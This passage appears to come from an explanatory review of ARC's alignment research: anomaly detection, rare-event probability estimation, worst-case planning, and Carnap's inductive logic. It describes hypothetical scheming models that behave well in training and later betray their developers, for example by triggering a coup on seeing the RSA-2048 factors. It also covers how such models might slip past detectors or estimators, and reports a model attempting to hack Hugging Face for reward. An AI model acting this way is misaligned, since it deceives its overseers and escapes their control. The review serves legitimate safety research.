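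This test can flag even an ordinary case. If a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond in view and ε is one in a billion, the algorithm can leave out any one of them. ARC thought this problem was manageable but considered another more severe. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in the training data, but later a thief tries and the AI stops him with a clever defense. "Nobody tried to steal it" explains all the training data but not this case, so the algorithm flags the defense just as it would flag a doctored picture.

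Matolcsi gives a more extreme example in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond. The guard AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place before leaving the vault. He doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this rescue and exclude sensor tampering. His colleagues agreed that such cases would cause false alarms but expected them to be rare, while he feared an alarm whenever a robber brought an unfamiliar drill. He adds that the disagreement may not mean much yet, because nobody has an algorithm whose false alarms could be counted.

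False alarms would matter less if an alarm only led to a closer look, and ARC argued that a detector used this way may be enough to catch deceptive models. The amount of checking depends on how rare deception is. If one output in a million is treacherous and the detector also flags 1% of the harmless ones, people would have to examine about 10,000 harmless outputs for each treacherous one. They would also need to be able to tell them apart before the harm was done.

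A detector could also miss a real betrayal. ARC's example was a video-prediction model whose goal is to maximize paperclips. During training, it predicts accurately because it has concluded that this will help it survive, so its answers vary only with its beliefs about the videos. After release, it gives false answers that help a robot rebellion, and its answers now vary with its strategy. ARC hoped that an explanation would separate these two mechanisms even though they use the same parts of the network.

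Matolcsi doubts that good explanations would expose a deceptive model, because a schemer that turns on its developers may be acting for the same reason as in training. It always does whatever it expects will bring it the most power in the long run. It may also have carried out small acts of subversion in training that nobody noticed, and a detector would then treat subversion as normal.

Whether the betrayal looks unusual depends on how specifically one describes the model's reason for acting. "It does whatever brings it power" covers both the good behavior and the betrayal, but "it concluded that honesty would bring it power" covers only the good behavior. In the interview with Filan, Xu answers that a check of the date would give a new result on the day of the betrayal. This answer relies on a specific description, and at the same level of detail, the honest guard's nanobots are also new.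 ARC therefore needs a rule for choosing the level of detail, and an explanation that predicts the model's behavior perfectly doesn't provide one.

### Checking a fast model against a slow one

Because anomalies are so hard to define, ARC often worked on a simpler problem called safe distillation. Developers have a slow model T that they trust, perhaps because it reasons at length in words they can read. They train a faster and smarter model U to give the same answers, but U might be a schemer that will give different answers after release. The detector has to flag the cases where U's answer differs from T's, in about the time it takes to run U. Running T every time would reveal these cases but take too long.

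This gives the word "anomaly" an exact meaning. As Matolcsi understood the plan, the detector would look for parts of U that do the same job as parts of T, and use them to predict T's answer. In his counterexample, T is minimax, which follows every possible line of chess play to the end and picks the move with the best guaranteed result, and U is a strong neural network that often chooses the same move. Minimax would take astronomically long on a real chess position. Matolcsi can't imagine matching U's activations with steps of minimax.

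He thinks more realistic cases are no easier. U might answer in a single pass while T writes out a long chain of thought, and if either can use Google, the problem of learned facts returns. He concludes that a trusted slow model clarifies the question but doesn't help answer it.

The chess example is a strong objection to matching the parts of two models, but ARC may not need to do that. The chess estimator Christiano hopes for would estimate the chance of winning directly from the rules and the network's weights, without minimax. In *Returning to ARC* he adds that it should identify changes to the network that would make deliberate bad play less likely. Nobody has built such an estimator, and it would detect only bad play that affects the result.

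### Tampering that is only half done

ARC's proposed answer to false alarms relies on the fragility of sensor tampering. Suppose a predictor can forecast what several cameras will show if the AI carries out only some of the actions in its plan. Half of an honest plan might leave the door unlocked, and the cameras would all show an empty vault. If the AI carried out half of a tampering plan, it might doctor only one of two cameras, so that one shows the diamond and the other shows an empty pedestal. The algorithm flags a plan if carrying out any part of it would make the cameras disagree. The honest guard with the nanobots should pass, because half of its defense would lead to a theft that every camera records.

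Matolcsi calls this a clever idea that might be useful in some cases, but he doesn't see what heuristic explanations add to it. Developers can already delete parts of a plan, or add noise to a model's activations, and look for signs of deception. He supports such experiments, but as far as he knows, ARC never worked out how an explanation would improve on them. Another problem is the number of partial plans. A plan with only 30 actions has more than a billion subsets, though he expects that an efficient search could deal with this.

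Matolcsi is more worried about delegated tampering, in which the AI might hire people to doctor the cameras or build another AI to do it. Deleting half of that plan would probably leave either a complete deception or none. ARC's idea was to delete parts of the explanation instead. Without the statement "the hired people will tamper with the second camera", the predicted picture would become inconsistent. But the explanation of an honest plan also contains statements such as "gravity is constant", and he doesn't know whether deleting that one would also make the picture inconsistent.

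The algorithm's remaining weakness is that it can flag an honest guard when the robber also tampers with the cameras. In this case, a robber tries to steal the diamond and doctor the cameras, while the guard protects the diamond and every camera. If the guard did only half of its job, the robber would doctor the undefended cameras and the footage would be inconsistent, so the algorithm would flag the guard. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.

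Matolcsi suspected that ARC had attached the fragility idea to its agenda as an afterthought, and he asked to be corrected if it had grown out of the earlier work. The appendix to ARC's 2022 post does contain a closely related proposal, which it states in terms of explanations. The diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera. In the training data the two sensors agree because they have a common cause, the diamond's being safe. On a new input, the algorithm looks for a selection of mechanisms that meets two conditions:

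- It accounts for nearly all of the agreement between the sensors in the training data.
- It accounts for each sensor's reading on the new input.

Among those selections, the algorithm chooses the one that least explains why the sensors agree on the new input. If the defense is honest, the selection has to include the link from the defense to the diamond's safety, and the diamond's safety explains the agreement. If a robber tampered with the sensors, the selection can include the effects on the camera and the plate but leave out that the same robber caused both. The agreement is then unexplained, so the algorithm raises an alarm.

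This version is more closely connected to heuristic explanations than Matolcsi thought, because it works on links in an explanation rather than on actions. It still depends on how the explanation divides into links, the question he raised about gravity. ARC said in 2022 that it had mostly put the proposal aside until it understood explanations better.

### Anomaly detectors on "quirky" language models

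Researchers outside ARC have tested simpler kinds of MAD. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to behave differently depending on a name in the prompt. The models try to answer correctly when the name is "Alice-like" and use a faulty rule when it is "Bob-like". The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and other simple topics.

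The detectors trained on easy questions with Alice-like names. They were then given harder questions with new names and had to identify which ones the model was answering in Bob's way. Most detectors measured how far the model's activations were from those on the trusted examples. The table gives the detectors' average score on some of the topics. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random Bob case as more suspicious than a random Alice case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

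| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Both models had learned the quirky behavior on all four topics, so the low scores mean that the detectors missed behavior that was present. No detector worked in every case. The best detector that had seen only trusted examples averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama, the more capable model. Most detectors that used activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks, and combining them with detectors of another type did not help in a simple test. Johnston and colleagues also found that an earlier design with a single name for each character had made the task too easy, because a detector could react to the name instead of the reasoning. They concluded that MAD might be useful when the stakes are low but needs advances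 before anyone relies on it when they are high.

These detectors looked for statistical outliers without using any explanation of the model, and Bob's rule was a mistake rather than a scheme, so the experiments don't settle whether ARC's version would do better. They do show that a detector that works on one model and task can easily fail on another.

Winer wrote in 2026 that he couldn't "even begin to articulate how MAD would work", and that he didn't think anyone else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic. But without a precise conjecture, nobody can prove or disprove that a detector could accept the honest nanobots and catch the schemer. Despite his objections, Matolcsi has more hope for MAD than for LPE, because he thinks MAD may at least produce some useful techniques.

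### Three traits in 10,000 prompts

Low probability estimation (LPE) doesn't require deciding what counts as unusual, because a detector defines what counts as a catastrophe. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi asks how well LPE would work on real inputs.

Suppose an analysis shows that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. The developers can check only 10,000 prompts, and each trait appears in two of them. If the traits are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is (2/10,000)³, or about one in 125 billion. But a person who writes a prompt with one of these traits may well include the others. If one prompt in 100,000 had all three, the true rate would be more than a million times the estimate, and a sample of 10,000 prompts would still contain no such prompt about 90% of the time.

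The correlation comes from the people who write prompts, so analyzing the model's weights may not reveal it. ARC's answer was that its estimates only have to be as good as the model's own. If the weights encode a link between unkindness and untruth, the explanation should include it, and if they don't, the model can't exploit the link either. Matolcsi finds this standard reasonable for catching a schemer. But it is too weak for ordinary uses, such as predicting how often a chatbot will turn hostile as Microsoft's "Sydney" did in 2023, because the weights probably don't encode how often users will provoke it.

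He also never found out what it means for a model to "know" a probability. ARC sometimes spoke of what gradient descent knows, but after a year there he still could not explain the phrase. More concretely, a scheming model might have its own estimate of how likely it is to see the signal for a coup, and developers might be able to extract that estimate. But extracting it is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The estimate would be in the model's activations when it makes its plan, and calculating probabilities over many inputs seems a roundabout way to reach it.

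Matolcsi's biggest worry is that good estimates may be impossible even when the inputs are exactly defined. As a test, he asks for the probability that ChatGPT, given a prompt of ten random dictionary words, writes at least a hundred words in reply and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could arrive at those words in countless unlikely ways, and he doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities.

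The matching sampling principle, read literally, doesn't require an answer to this question. For an event with a probability of one in a trillion, a sample of feasible size would almost always give an estimate of zero, and a mechanistic estimator that also gave zero would match it. ARC therefore needs more than the principle guarantees, at least for the rare events that matter to safety. Christiano's 2026 plan allows extra computation and advice for very specific questions, but ARC has not shown how much this question would need.

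### A signal that no test can contain

Developers could also use a risk estimate without believing it. An algorithm would search for kinds of input on which the estimated risk is high, and the developers would train the model to lower the estimate. Matolcsi thinks this is promising and that tools simpler than ARC's could already be useful for it. He worries that it is very hard to describe a realistic class of inputs on which a model would misbehave without being able to name a single example. The estimate would also have to stay accurate while developers were training the model to lower it, or training might lower the estimate without making the model safer.

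A deceptive model could wait for a signal that no such search would find. Christiano's old example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge and that nobody has factored. A model could behave perfectly until it sees the factors and then attempt a coup. It doesn't need to have the factors in advance, since it can check them by multiplying. Computers may some day be powerful enough to find the factors, and a model that saw them could then infer that its training ended long ago.

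Testers cannot write the factors into a prompt. The factors have a negligible probability of appearing in any class of inputs that developers can construct today, far below one in 10³⁰⁰ if the digits are random. Even a perfect estimator would give a risk of that size, and training against that estimate would not change the model.

Watching the training doesn't solve the problem, because nobody involved in the training knows the factors. An observer could at most see the model learn to check for them. MAD might do better, because the check would first succeed on the day of the coup, which would be an anomaly. But ARC would then again need a way to tell harmless anomalies from dangerous ones. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that it will need a more sophisticated form of LPE for such signals, and he knew of no proposal for one.

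### Rare outputs of small language models

ARC first tested LPE on language models in Wu and Hilton (2024), *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using three small models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were sequences of random tokens (words or pieces of words) of eight kinds, such as English words or fragments of Python code. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction for the next one. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true frequencies, and chose tokens that were the top prediction for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each method was then limited to 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

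Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate. Suppose a model gives the target output only when the first token is one that appears there once in a million inputs. One can sample from a distribution in which that token comes first half the time, and count each hit as 1/500,000 instead of 1. The weighted average is still correct, and a few runs are enough to estimate it. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to choose which tokens to favor.

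Their heuristic method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), relies on the presumption of independence. It records the model's final activations on a sample of inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n real activations into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion. QLD estimates the target token's probability as the share of artificial activations that would produce it.

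Both forms of importance sampling beat QLD, which beat a simple method that fitted a bell curve. All of these methods did better than plain sampling. Matolcsi called the work interesting but ultimately a negative result for ARC's methods.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the rare event, which is sometimes infeasible. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits, nobody can find an input that gives a particular hash. But we can easily estimate the probability of that hash as 1/2²⁵⁶ by treating the function as random. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate also amounts to adversarial training, which developers already do, while QLD might offer a new way to reduce rare failures.

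The tests were far from the failures that worry ARC. The outputs were single tokens, which a developer could simply block, and the tokens in each input were independent of each other. Wu and Hilton pointed out that a formal definition can cover more than it seems to. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could be defined as GPT-4 ending its answer with "YES" when asked whether the code has bugs.

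Later work has made the 2024 ranking less clear. Importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest outputs, so it estimated their probability as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. They propose a measure that stays finite at zero and lets developers choose how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. The 2024 measure fixes that balance, with a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

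Parulekar and Liu also introduced a new method, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one activation in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on for five thresholds, the event has a probability of one in 100,000. When they counted underestimates and overestimates about equally, the new method beat the strongest older method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates heavily, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. QLD's two parts are uncorrelated but not independent, which seems to cause the overestimates.

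So a method based on independence now sometimes outperforms the alternatives, although it does so because of a bias that happens to be cautious. Neither QLD nor the new method is mechanistic by ARC's current standard, since both fit a description of the activations to samples and rely on it for unseen inputs. ARC's cumulant propagation meets the standard and can estimate rare outputs, but so far it has done so only for random networks.

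### Could a model game its explanation?

Many AI safety researchers worry about training-gaming, in which a model does whatever training rewards, regardless of what its developers intended. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked why a model that games tests of its behavior might not also learn to game the explanation.

Christiano replied that a model can control its behavior but does not have the same control over how it produces that behavior. A schemer can act exactly like an honest model on every training example, so no score based on those examples can distinguish the two. A mechanistic score could, because it depends on how the model thinks and what that thinking would lead to outside training. He said ARC would test any proposed algorithm against models that are trying to get a good score, including a schemer that wants to take over. He expects ARC's methods to work even if training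 reliably produces training-gaming, while he thinks other approaches depend on finding details of training that prevent it.

This explains why an explanation is a harder target than a test, but it doesn't show that ARC's estimator would be hard to fool. Training could fool it without the model intending to deceive, because training lowers the estimated risk wherever that is easiest, which may be where the estimator is wrong. ARC's existing guarantees are for random weights, not weights trained against an estimator. If ARC's running update of the explanation missed some structure that training had added, further training could exploit the gap. Winer's description of the plan calls for an estimator that is "adversarially robust", but ARC has yet to build one for trained networks of any useful size.

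### What should the estimate be about?

Another commenter argued that even a complete explanation of a model would not capture whether it is aligned, because alignment is a relation between the model, the people it serves, what they meant, and the circumstances. The same literal reading of an instruction can be helpful in one situation and negligent or manipulative in another. To judge whether an employee did what a manager wanted, one needs to know the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, who else was affected, and whether the employee could have asked for clarification. The weights determine what a model computes, but not which of these factors matter. The commenter accepted that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a model hid information or took an irreversible step without asking for confirmation.

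Christiano addressed the same issue when someone else asked how ARC would preserve the intended meaning of a property. ARC is currently working on purely computational questions, where the meaning is exact. It will next turn to things that people can observe and easily define. The hard part will be referring to something that nobody can define directly, such as whether a diamond is really present. ARC would like to describe it as whatever causes certain patterns in the observations, but Christiano called this "far from a complete story".

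Christiano suggested detecting takeover attempts by asking the estimator how likely something would be to look horribly wrong if he investigated an incident. The estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. If the model could hide its actions from any investigator, one could ask about an imaginary investigation with every AI system shut down. He thinks answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wants, though he does not consider them bulletproof.

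This answers part of the objection, because people still make the judgment and the estimator only has to predict their verdict. Attempted coups are a better case for ARC than misread instructions, since most investigators would agree about them. But the estimator would need a learned description of how investigators think, which would have all the difficulties of learned facts. There is also no single verdict to predict when reasonable people would disagree about what somebody wanted.

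Winer accepts that ARC needs something more general to align a model to. He says this must be a mathematically exact function that scores the model's outputs or states of the world, though it can be slow and impractical. He doubts that any short list of rules could capture morality. The best current ideas have the AI defer to the user's future self, or to its own guess about what an idealized version of the user would want. He favors a modest combination, in which the AI helps users stay safe and learn about the world according to their current preferences and leaves hard questions to their later judgment.

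An AI that scores well when its user approves has a reason to influence the user. Training would have to reward it for improving the world, not for making the user think it has improved, which is the same problem as the diamond and the camera. Winer notes that MAD, if it worked, might be able to tell real improvements from apparent ones. He would like to start on the question himself, but he thinks very few people understand both ARC's methods and the rest of the field well enough to make progress on it.

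## Is it a mistake to plan for the worst case?

Some of the cases that trouble ARC's plan may never come up. Ordinary training may never scramble a network's weights, and no model may ever wait for the factors of RSA-2048 before attempting a coup. ARC plans for such cases on purpose. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, lists the agenda's target simply as "Worst Case". That phrase can mean three different things:

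- The worst generalization: good behavior in training leaves open what a model will do elsewhere, and training happens to produce a dangerous model, such as a schemer.
- The worst network: somebody chooses the weights to be as hard to explain as possible.
- The worst input: the model behaves well almost everywhere but meets a rare input that makes it cause a catastrophe.

ARC commits fully to planning for the worst way a model could generalize. It wants a method that works no matter what kind of model comes out of training, so that nobody has to predict the outcome.

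ARC's commitment to planning for the worst case is nearly as strong for inputs. ARC argues that ordinary training, which improves average performance, can fail to control rare events that do serious harm. In a talk on low probability estimation, Hilton added that a failure too rare to show up in a billion runs can become much more common when the inputs change. ARC would therefore search for the kinds of input on which failure is most likely. But it would estimate a probability of failure for each kind, so it could still miss one bad input among a trillion harmless ones.

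ARC makes a more limited claim about the worst case. The main version of the matching sampling principle in *Competing with sampling* covers every possible setting of the weights, but it assumes the estimator is given the most helpful explanation of the permitted length. If ARC has to find the explanation itself, the claim covers only networks whose training ARC can watch, not finished weights that someone else may have obfuscated. The training can use any algorithm, even one designed to obfuscate the network it produces.

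### Builder and Breaker

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano described how he plans for the worst generalization. He wants to avoid "egregious" misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes a training algorithm and looks for any plausible story in which it leads to such an AI or can't compete with unsafe methods. If he finds one, he changes or replaces the algorithm and starts again. A story counts even if it's unlikely, as long as it's consistent with what he knows about the world.

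The ELK report presented this method as a dialogue between a Builder, who proposes strategies, and a Breaker, who looks for ways they could fail. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* suggests treating the dialogue as a cooperative game, because both players have the same goal.

One round in Christiano's essay begins with imitative generalization, a proposal for AI systems that predict video. Gradient descent would normally pick any model that predicts the footage, even one that nobody can understand. Under the proposal, developers would instead look for a model of the world that people can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants. People would have to find the model plausible and be able to use it to predict the next pixel. Christiano hoped that they could also use it to work out whether somebody had hacked the camera.

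In his failure story, the best model of the world describes only atoms. The computer that stores the footage is part of that world, so people can predict every pixel by reading the atoms in its memory. Specifying which atoms make up the diamond would lengthen the model without improving any prediction, so a search that prefers short models would leave that out. People could then predict the footage accurately without knowing whether the diamond was safe.

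Christiano next found that the story didn't make sense, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But a more realistic version, in which the AI uses concepts that are simpler than atoms but just as foreign to people, had the same problem. He concluded that this could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

The process can end well in two ways. Christiano might find a precise algorithm with no failure story, which he would then build and test. Or he might find that every algorithm fails in the same simple situation, which would at least show why alignment is hard. In 2021 he gave himself a 25–50% chance of reaching the first outcome. He thought the method was fast because thinking of one failure is often easier than working out how an algorithm behaves in practice.

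Christiano's optimism rests partly on an analogy with software. A badly written program for unzipping files might let a malicious file record everything the user types, but a well-written one prevents this whatever the file contains. Christiano feels that if code he wrote began looking for ingenious ways to kill him, he must have made a similarly avoidable mistake. One commenter compared alignment to building bridges, which rarely collapse even though most conceivable designs would. Christiano agreed that he wouldn't expect anybody to design a bridge that stands up in the worst case. Engineers rely on knowing what loads and materials to expect. If aligning an AI is more like building a bridge than like writing secure software, his method may require something that nobody can achieve.

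### Training is not an enemy

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). A misaligned AI works against its developers, so blocking a few of its ways of getting through training achieves little, because it will look for others. Gradient descent is not an adversary, so if half of the models it might find are aligned, developers have an even chance of getting an aligned one. The risk from training therefore depends on how common dangerous models are, not on whether any exist. Shlegeris had noticed that he was confusing these two arguments himself.

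This is a serious objection to rejecting an algorithm because of one plausible story. Suppose one training method produces a schemer in half of its runs and another in one run out of a thousand. Breaker can tell a plausible story against both, so Builder has to give up both, even though switching to the safer method would remove nearly all the danger. The objection is weaker if the world trains many powerful models. A thousand independent runs of the safer method would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one schemer.

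The method also depends on what counts as plausible. A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that a strict standard turns it into planning for typical cases, while a loose one turns it into paranoia about anything physically possible. Christiano agreed that this was a spectrum but saw no need to draw a firm line, as long as the most plausible remaining failure became less plausible over time.

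Worst-case assumptions can also make a problem impossible. In the discussion under *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a commenter who had written a doctoral thesis on such assumptions expected most of them to do so. For example, the commenter thought the techniques of the time could not make language models robust against every adversarial input, and that even a fairly restricted attacker would be impossible to stop without making the model worse at its ordinary work. The commenter was more hopeful that assumptions based on experiments would still hold as AI approached human-level ability.

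The discussion also produced a partial answer. No method can predict well in every possible world, but some methods can do nearly as well as the best of a fixed set of strategies in every world. Avoiding deliberate harm might be a similarly modest goal, though nobody has shown it is achievable. The matching sampling principle is also modest in this way, since it requires an estimator only to do as well as sampling, not to be accurate for every network.

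Another complaint is that Builder and Breaker get no feedback from real systems, so their verdicts depend on what they can imagine. A theorist who designs an algorithm for graphs can write down the exact graph that defeats it, but nobody can describe an imaginary future in full. Christiano acknowledged this difference. He wanted theoretical and applied work to go on at the same time, and guessed that there might be a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming. Even a very good algorithm would need experiments to show, for example, whether it needs 1.01 or 101 times the resources of the unsafe version. He expected there to be orders of magnitude more applied work than theory.

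The models in Christiano's stories are also unrealistic. They simulate physics at a low level or deduce conclusions from axioms, which real networks don't do. Christiano replied that powerful models will take similar steps, and that a method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on complex reasoning. He knew of no alignment method that relied on complexity. A large, messy network is more likely to contain some part that researchers understand, but they are less likely to be able to understand every part.

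This justifies trying simple cases first. But real networks differ from imaginary ones in more than complexity. They all come from a particular kind of training on data about one world, and may share regularities that would make them easier to align. Someone who plans for every plausible model can't use those regularities. Vaintrob had a similar reason for wanting ARC to start with realistic systems.

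### Planning for a bad world without expecting one

Some reasons to plan for the worst case don't require believing that it will happen. Shlegeris gives the example of cryptographers, who assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they know this is usually false. A code that is safe under this assumption is also safe when nobody is listening, and if no such code exists, they learn that they need to protect the messages in another way. Christiano's 2021 method works the same way. Shlegeris notes that this defense of worst-case planning fails once somebody shows that the assumption makes the problem impossible.

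Shlegeris's other main reason is that effort does the most good in scenarios where the risk of disaster is near 50%. Suppose the chance of avoiding disaster is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of how far alignment research has progressed relative to the difficulty of the problem. If the risk of disaster is p, a little extra progress reduces it in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same progress reduces the risk about 25 times as much in the middle. Someone who thinks the overall risk is low should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, but not on nearly hopeless ones, where extra progress also achieves little.

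Christiano's argument in *Returning to ARC* is closer to this second reason than to the cryptographer's. He thinks existing methods will more likely than not scale, and presents ARC as a backup in case they don't. He says that most alignment work should now aim at scientific understanding, and only a little at fundamentally new methods.

His case for the backup is that many other methods could fail together. Researchers try to learn which features of training affect how a model generalizes, and then adjust them. They might change the training environments or train the model on documents about how it should behave. These methods assume that developers can change how a model generalizes without making it much less capable. If very capable models end up training-gaming whatever the details, none of these methods will work.

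ARC wants to avoid that bet by training on its estimate of how the model will behave elsewhere. When a reader said this still sounded like research on generalization, Christiano said that was fair, since ARC's learned description of the real world also has to generalize.

### How realistic is training-gaming?

Christiano says that AI systems are already "fully aware that they are being evaluated". If so, a model that wanted to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation. If training accidentally nudged a capable model towards such a goal, further training might reinforce the change instead of correcting it. But he describes the systems of 2026 as obsessed with their immediate tasks, and he thinks they would try to take over only if that helped with the task. He also says it isn't clear whether scaling up current training would make models robustly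 seek reward. He gives no measurements for these claims.

In *Returning to ARC*, he also points to a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward. He thinks nothing conceptually surprising has to change before a model would try to take over the US government. Smarter models would only have to do similar things on a larger scale.

If a model has attempted such a hack for reward, it is hard to dismiss the worst generalization as purely hypothetical. But the training-gaming that ARC fears is a stable tendency to do whatever training rewards, and one incident can't establish that. Nor can it show that the tendency would appear however developers trained the model, which is what would defeat the other methods.

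To settle that, researchers would need to compare models trained in different ways. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* had the impression, not based on a count, that recent security incidents had occurred at about the same rate in all models, although their developers had taken very different approaches to alignment and invested very different amounts in it. That would suggest that the details of training matter little. Christiano thinks developers could push existing methods much harder than they have.

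The incident also isn't evidence about the worst-case network, because an agent can break into a company without having weights that are unusually hard to explain. Researchers who worry about training-gaming might reasonably accept that part of ARC's plan and still think it wasteful to require a method that works for any training algorithm.

### Average cases plus advice

ARC has since changed the order of its work. In the Mike's-Eye View, the matching sampling principle is a claim about the average over random networks of a given design. The proof by Wu and colleagues also limits only the average error over random weights, so the error on a few networks could be large. Training might produce one of those networks, since it selects weights that do something random ones don't.

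Advice is supposed to close this gap by turning a worst case into an average one. Winer borrows the idea from sophistication, a way of measuring how much structure an object has. For example, a million-bit string in which every second bit copies the one before it is extremely rare among all million-bit strings, but it is typical among strings made of matching pairs if its 500,000 free bits look random. The string's sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes this narrower set, and here that program is very short. Similarly, a trained network might be a typical member of some unusual family of networks. The advice would describe the family, so an estimator that works on its typical members would work on the network.

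ARC's work on two-layer networks already combines the average case and the worst case. The first layer's weights are random, and the estimator only has to be accurate on average over them, but the second layer's weights can be anything. Cumulant propagation is not enough here because it ignores high-order cumulants, and an adversary could choose a second layer for which those are the largest. So the estimator also receives advice that depends on the second layer.

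In making this change, ARC concedes one of the criticisms. When it wrote the ELK report, it kept a strategy until somebody thought of a story in which the strategy failed. *Competing with sampling* says that ARC's earlier work on estimating mathematical quantities had no particular benchmark either. Now ARC can measure an estimator's error and compare it with that of sampling, and its own methods can lose, as they did on the deep networks in the first phase of its public contest.

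ARC has not conceded that it should study more realistic models, since a network with random weights has learned nothing and is no closer to a chatbot than the atom simulators in Christiano's stories. It still has its original goal of finding advice that works for any network whose training it can watch. In his 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano said that ARC's recent changes move the difficulty to earlier steps and make the rest of the path look more plausible. Finding the advice is now one of those earlier steps, and without it ARC would have good estimates only for networks that don't need aligning, such as those with random weights.

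## Did earlier attempts to formalize inductive reasoning succeed?

ARC's plan would be more credible if someone had already made uncertain reasoning as exact as proof. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi notes that mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments, but nobody has created a formal language for them as logicians did for proofs. He thinks such a language would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics. When he left ARC, it had made little progress on one and had set that work aside to work on neural networks more directly.

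Gottlob Frege published the first formal language for general mathematical reasoning in 1879. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to write all of mathematics in such a language and to prove by elementary means that it could never produce a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that the proof Hilbert wanted was impossible, but formal languages remained in use. Programs called proof assistants now check proofs written in them line by line. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used one to check the four color theorem, whose original proof many mathematicians had distrusted because it relied on a long computer calculation.

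This worked because no later discovery can invalidate a valid proof, so a checker only has to compare each line with the earlier lines and a fixed list of rules. The conclusion of a heuristic argument can change. A program that checked the first twin prime estimate would have found nothing wrong with it, though a better argument later changed the figure. ARC says in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that it is trying to combine interpretability with formal verification, which means proving that a program behaves as it should. If it uses heuristic arguments for this, it gives up the permanence that made proofs so simple to check.

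### Carnap's inductive logic

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap spent most of his time from 1942 until his death in 1970 on a logic of uncertain reasoning. His 1945 paper *On Inductive Logic* sets out the central idea. Evidence implies a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the evidence is true. Carnap said that if the hypothesis is true in three quarters of those situations, the evidence confirms it to degree 3/4. The degree depends on how much weight each situation gets, and he wanted to fix the weights from the form of the language alone.

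Suppose a language has names for four swans and one predicate, "white". There are 16 ways to say which swans are white. Giving each of them a weight of 1/16, which seems natural, makes it impossible to learn from experience. If the first three swans are white, two possibilities remain, and the fourth swan is white in one of them, so its probability is still 1/2.

Carnap instead gave equal weight to each possible number of white swans, from zero to four, and divided that weight equally among the arrangements with that number. Two arrangements fit the evidence that the first three are white:

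- All four are white: 1/5, because only one arrangement has four white swans.
- Only the fourth is not white: 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20, because four arrangements have three white swans.

The probability that the fourth swan is white is therefore (1/5) / (1/5 + 1/20) = 4/5. Carnap's general rule is (s₁ + w)/(s + k), where s is the number of things examined, s₁ is the number of those that have the property, k is the number of kinds of thing the language can distinguish, and w is the number of those kinds that have the property. Here the rule gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), which is also 4/5.

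The rule's predictions depend on the vocabulary. Adding a second predicate, such as "large", gives four kinds of swan, two of them white. If all three swans observed so far are white, the rule gives a probability of 5/7 that the next one is white. With ten predicates, the probability falls to 515/1,027, barely more than one half, even though the evidence is the same.

General laws get much lower probabilities than single predictions. With one predicate and N swans in the world, the probability that all of them are white after s white ones is (s + 1)/(N + 1). After 100 white swans in a population of a million, this is about one in 9,900, and in an infinite population it is zero. Carnap replied that people rarely need the whole law. An engineer who relies on a law of mechanics needs it to hold for this bridge, and the rule gives the next swan a 101/102 chance of being white. This is a fair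 account of what engineers need, but under his rule no finite amount of evidence could raise the probability of a law about infinitely many things above zero. Jaakko Hintikka and others later suggested ways around this.

### Grue swans and unlearnable patterns

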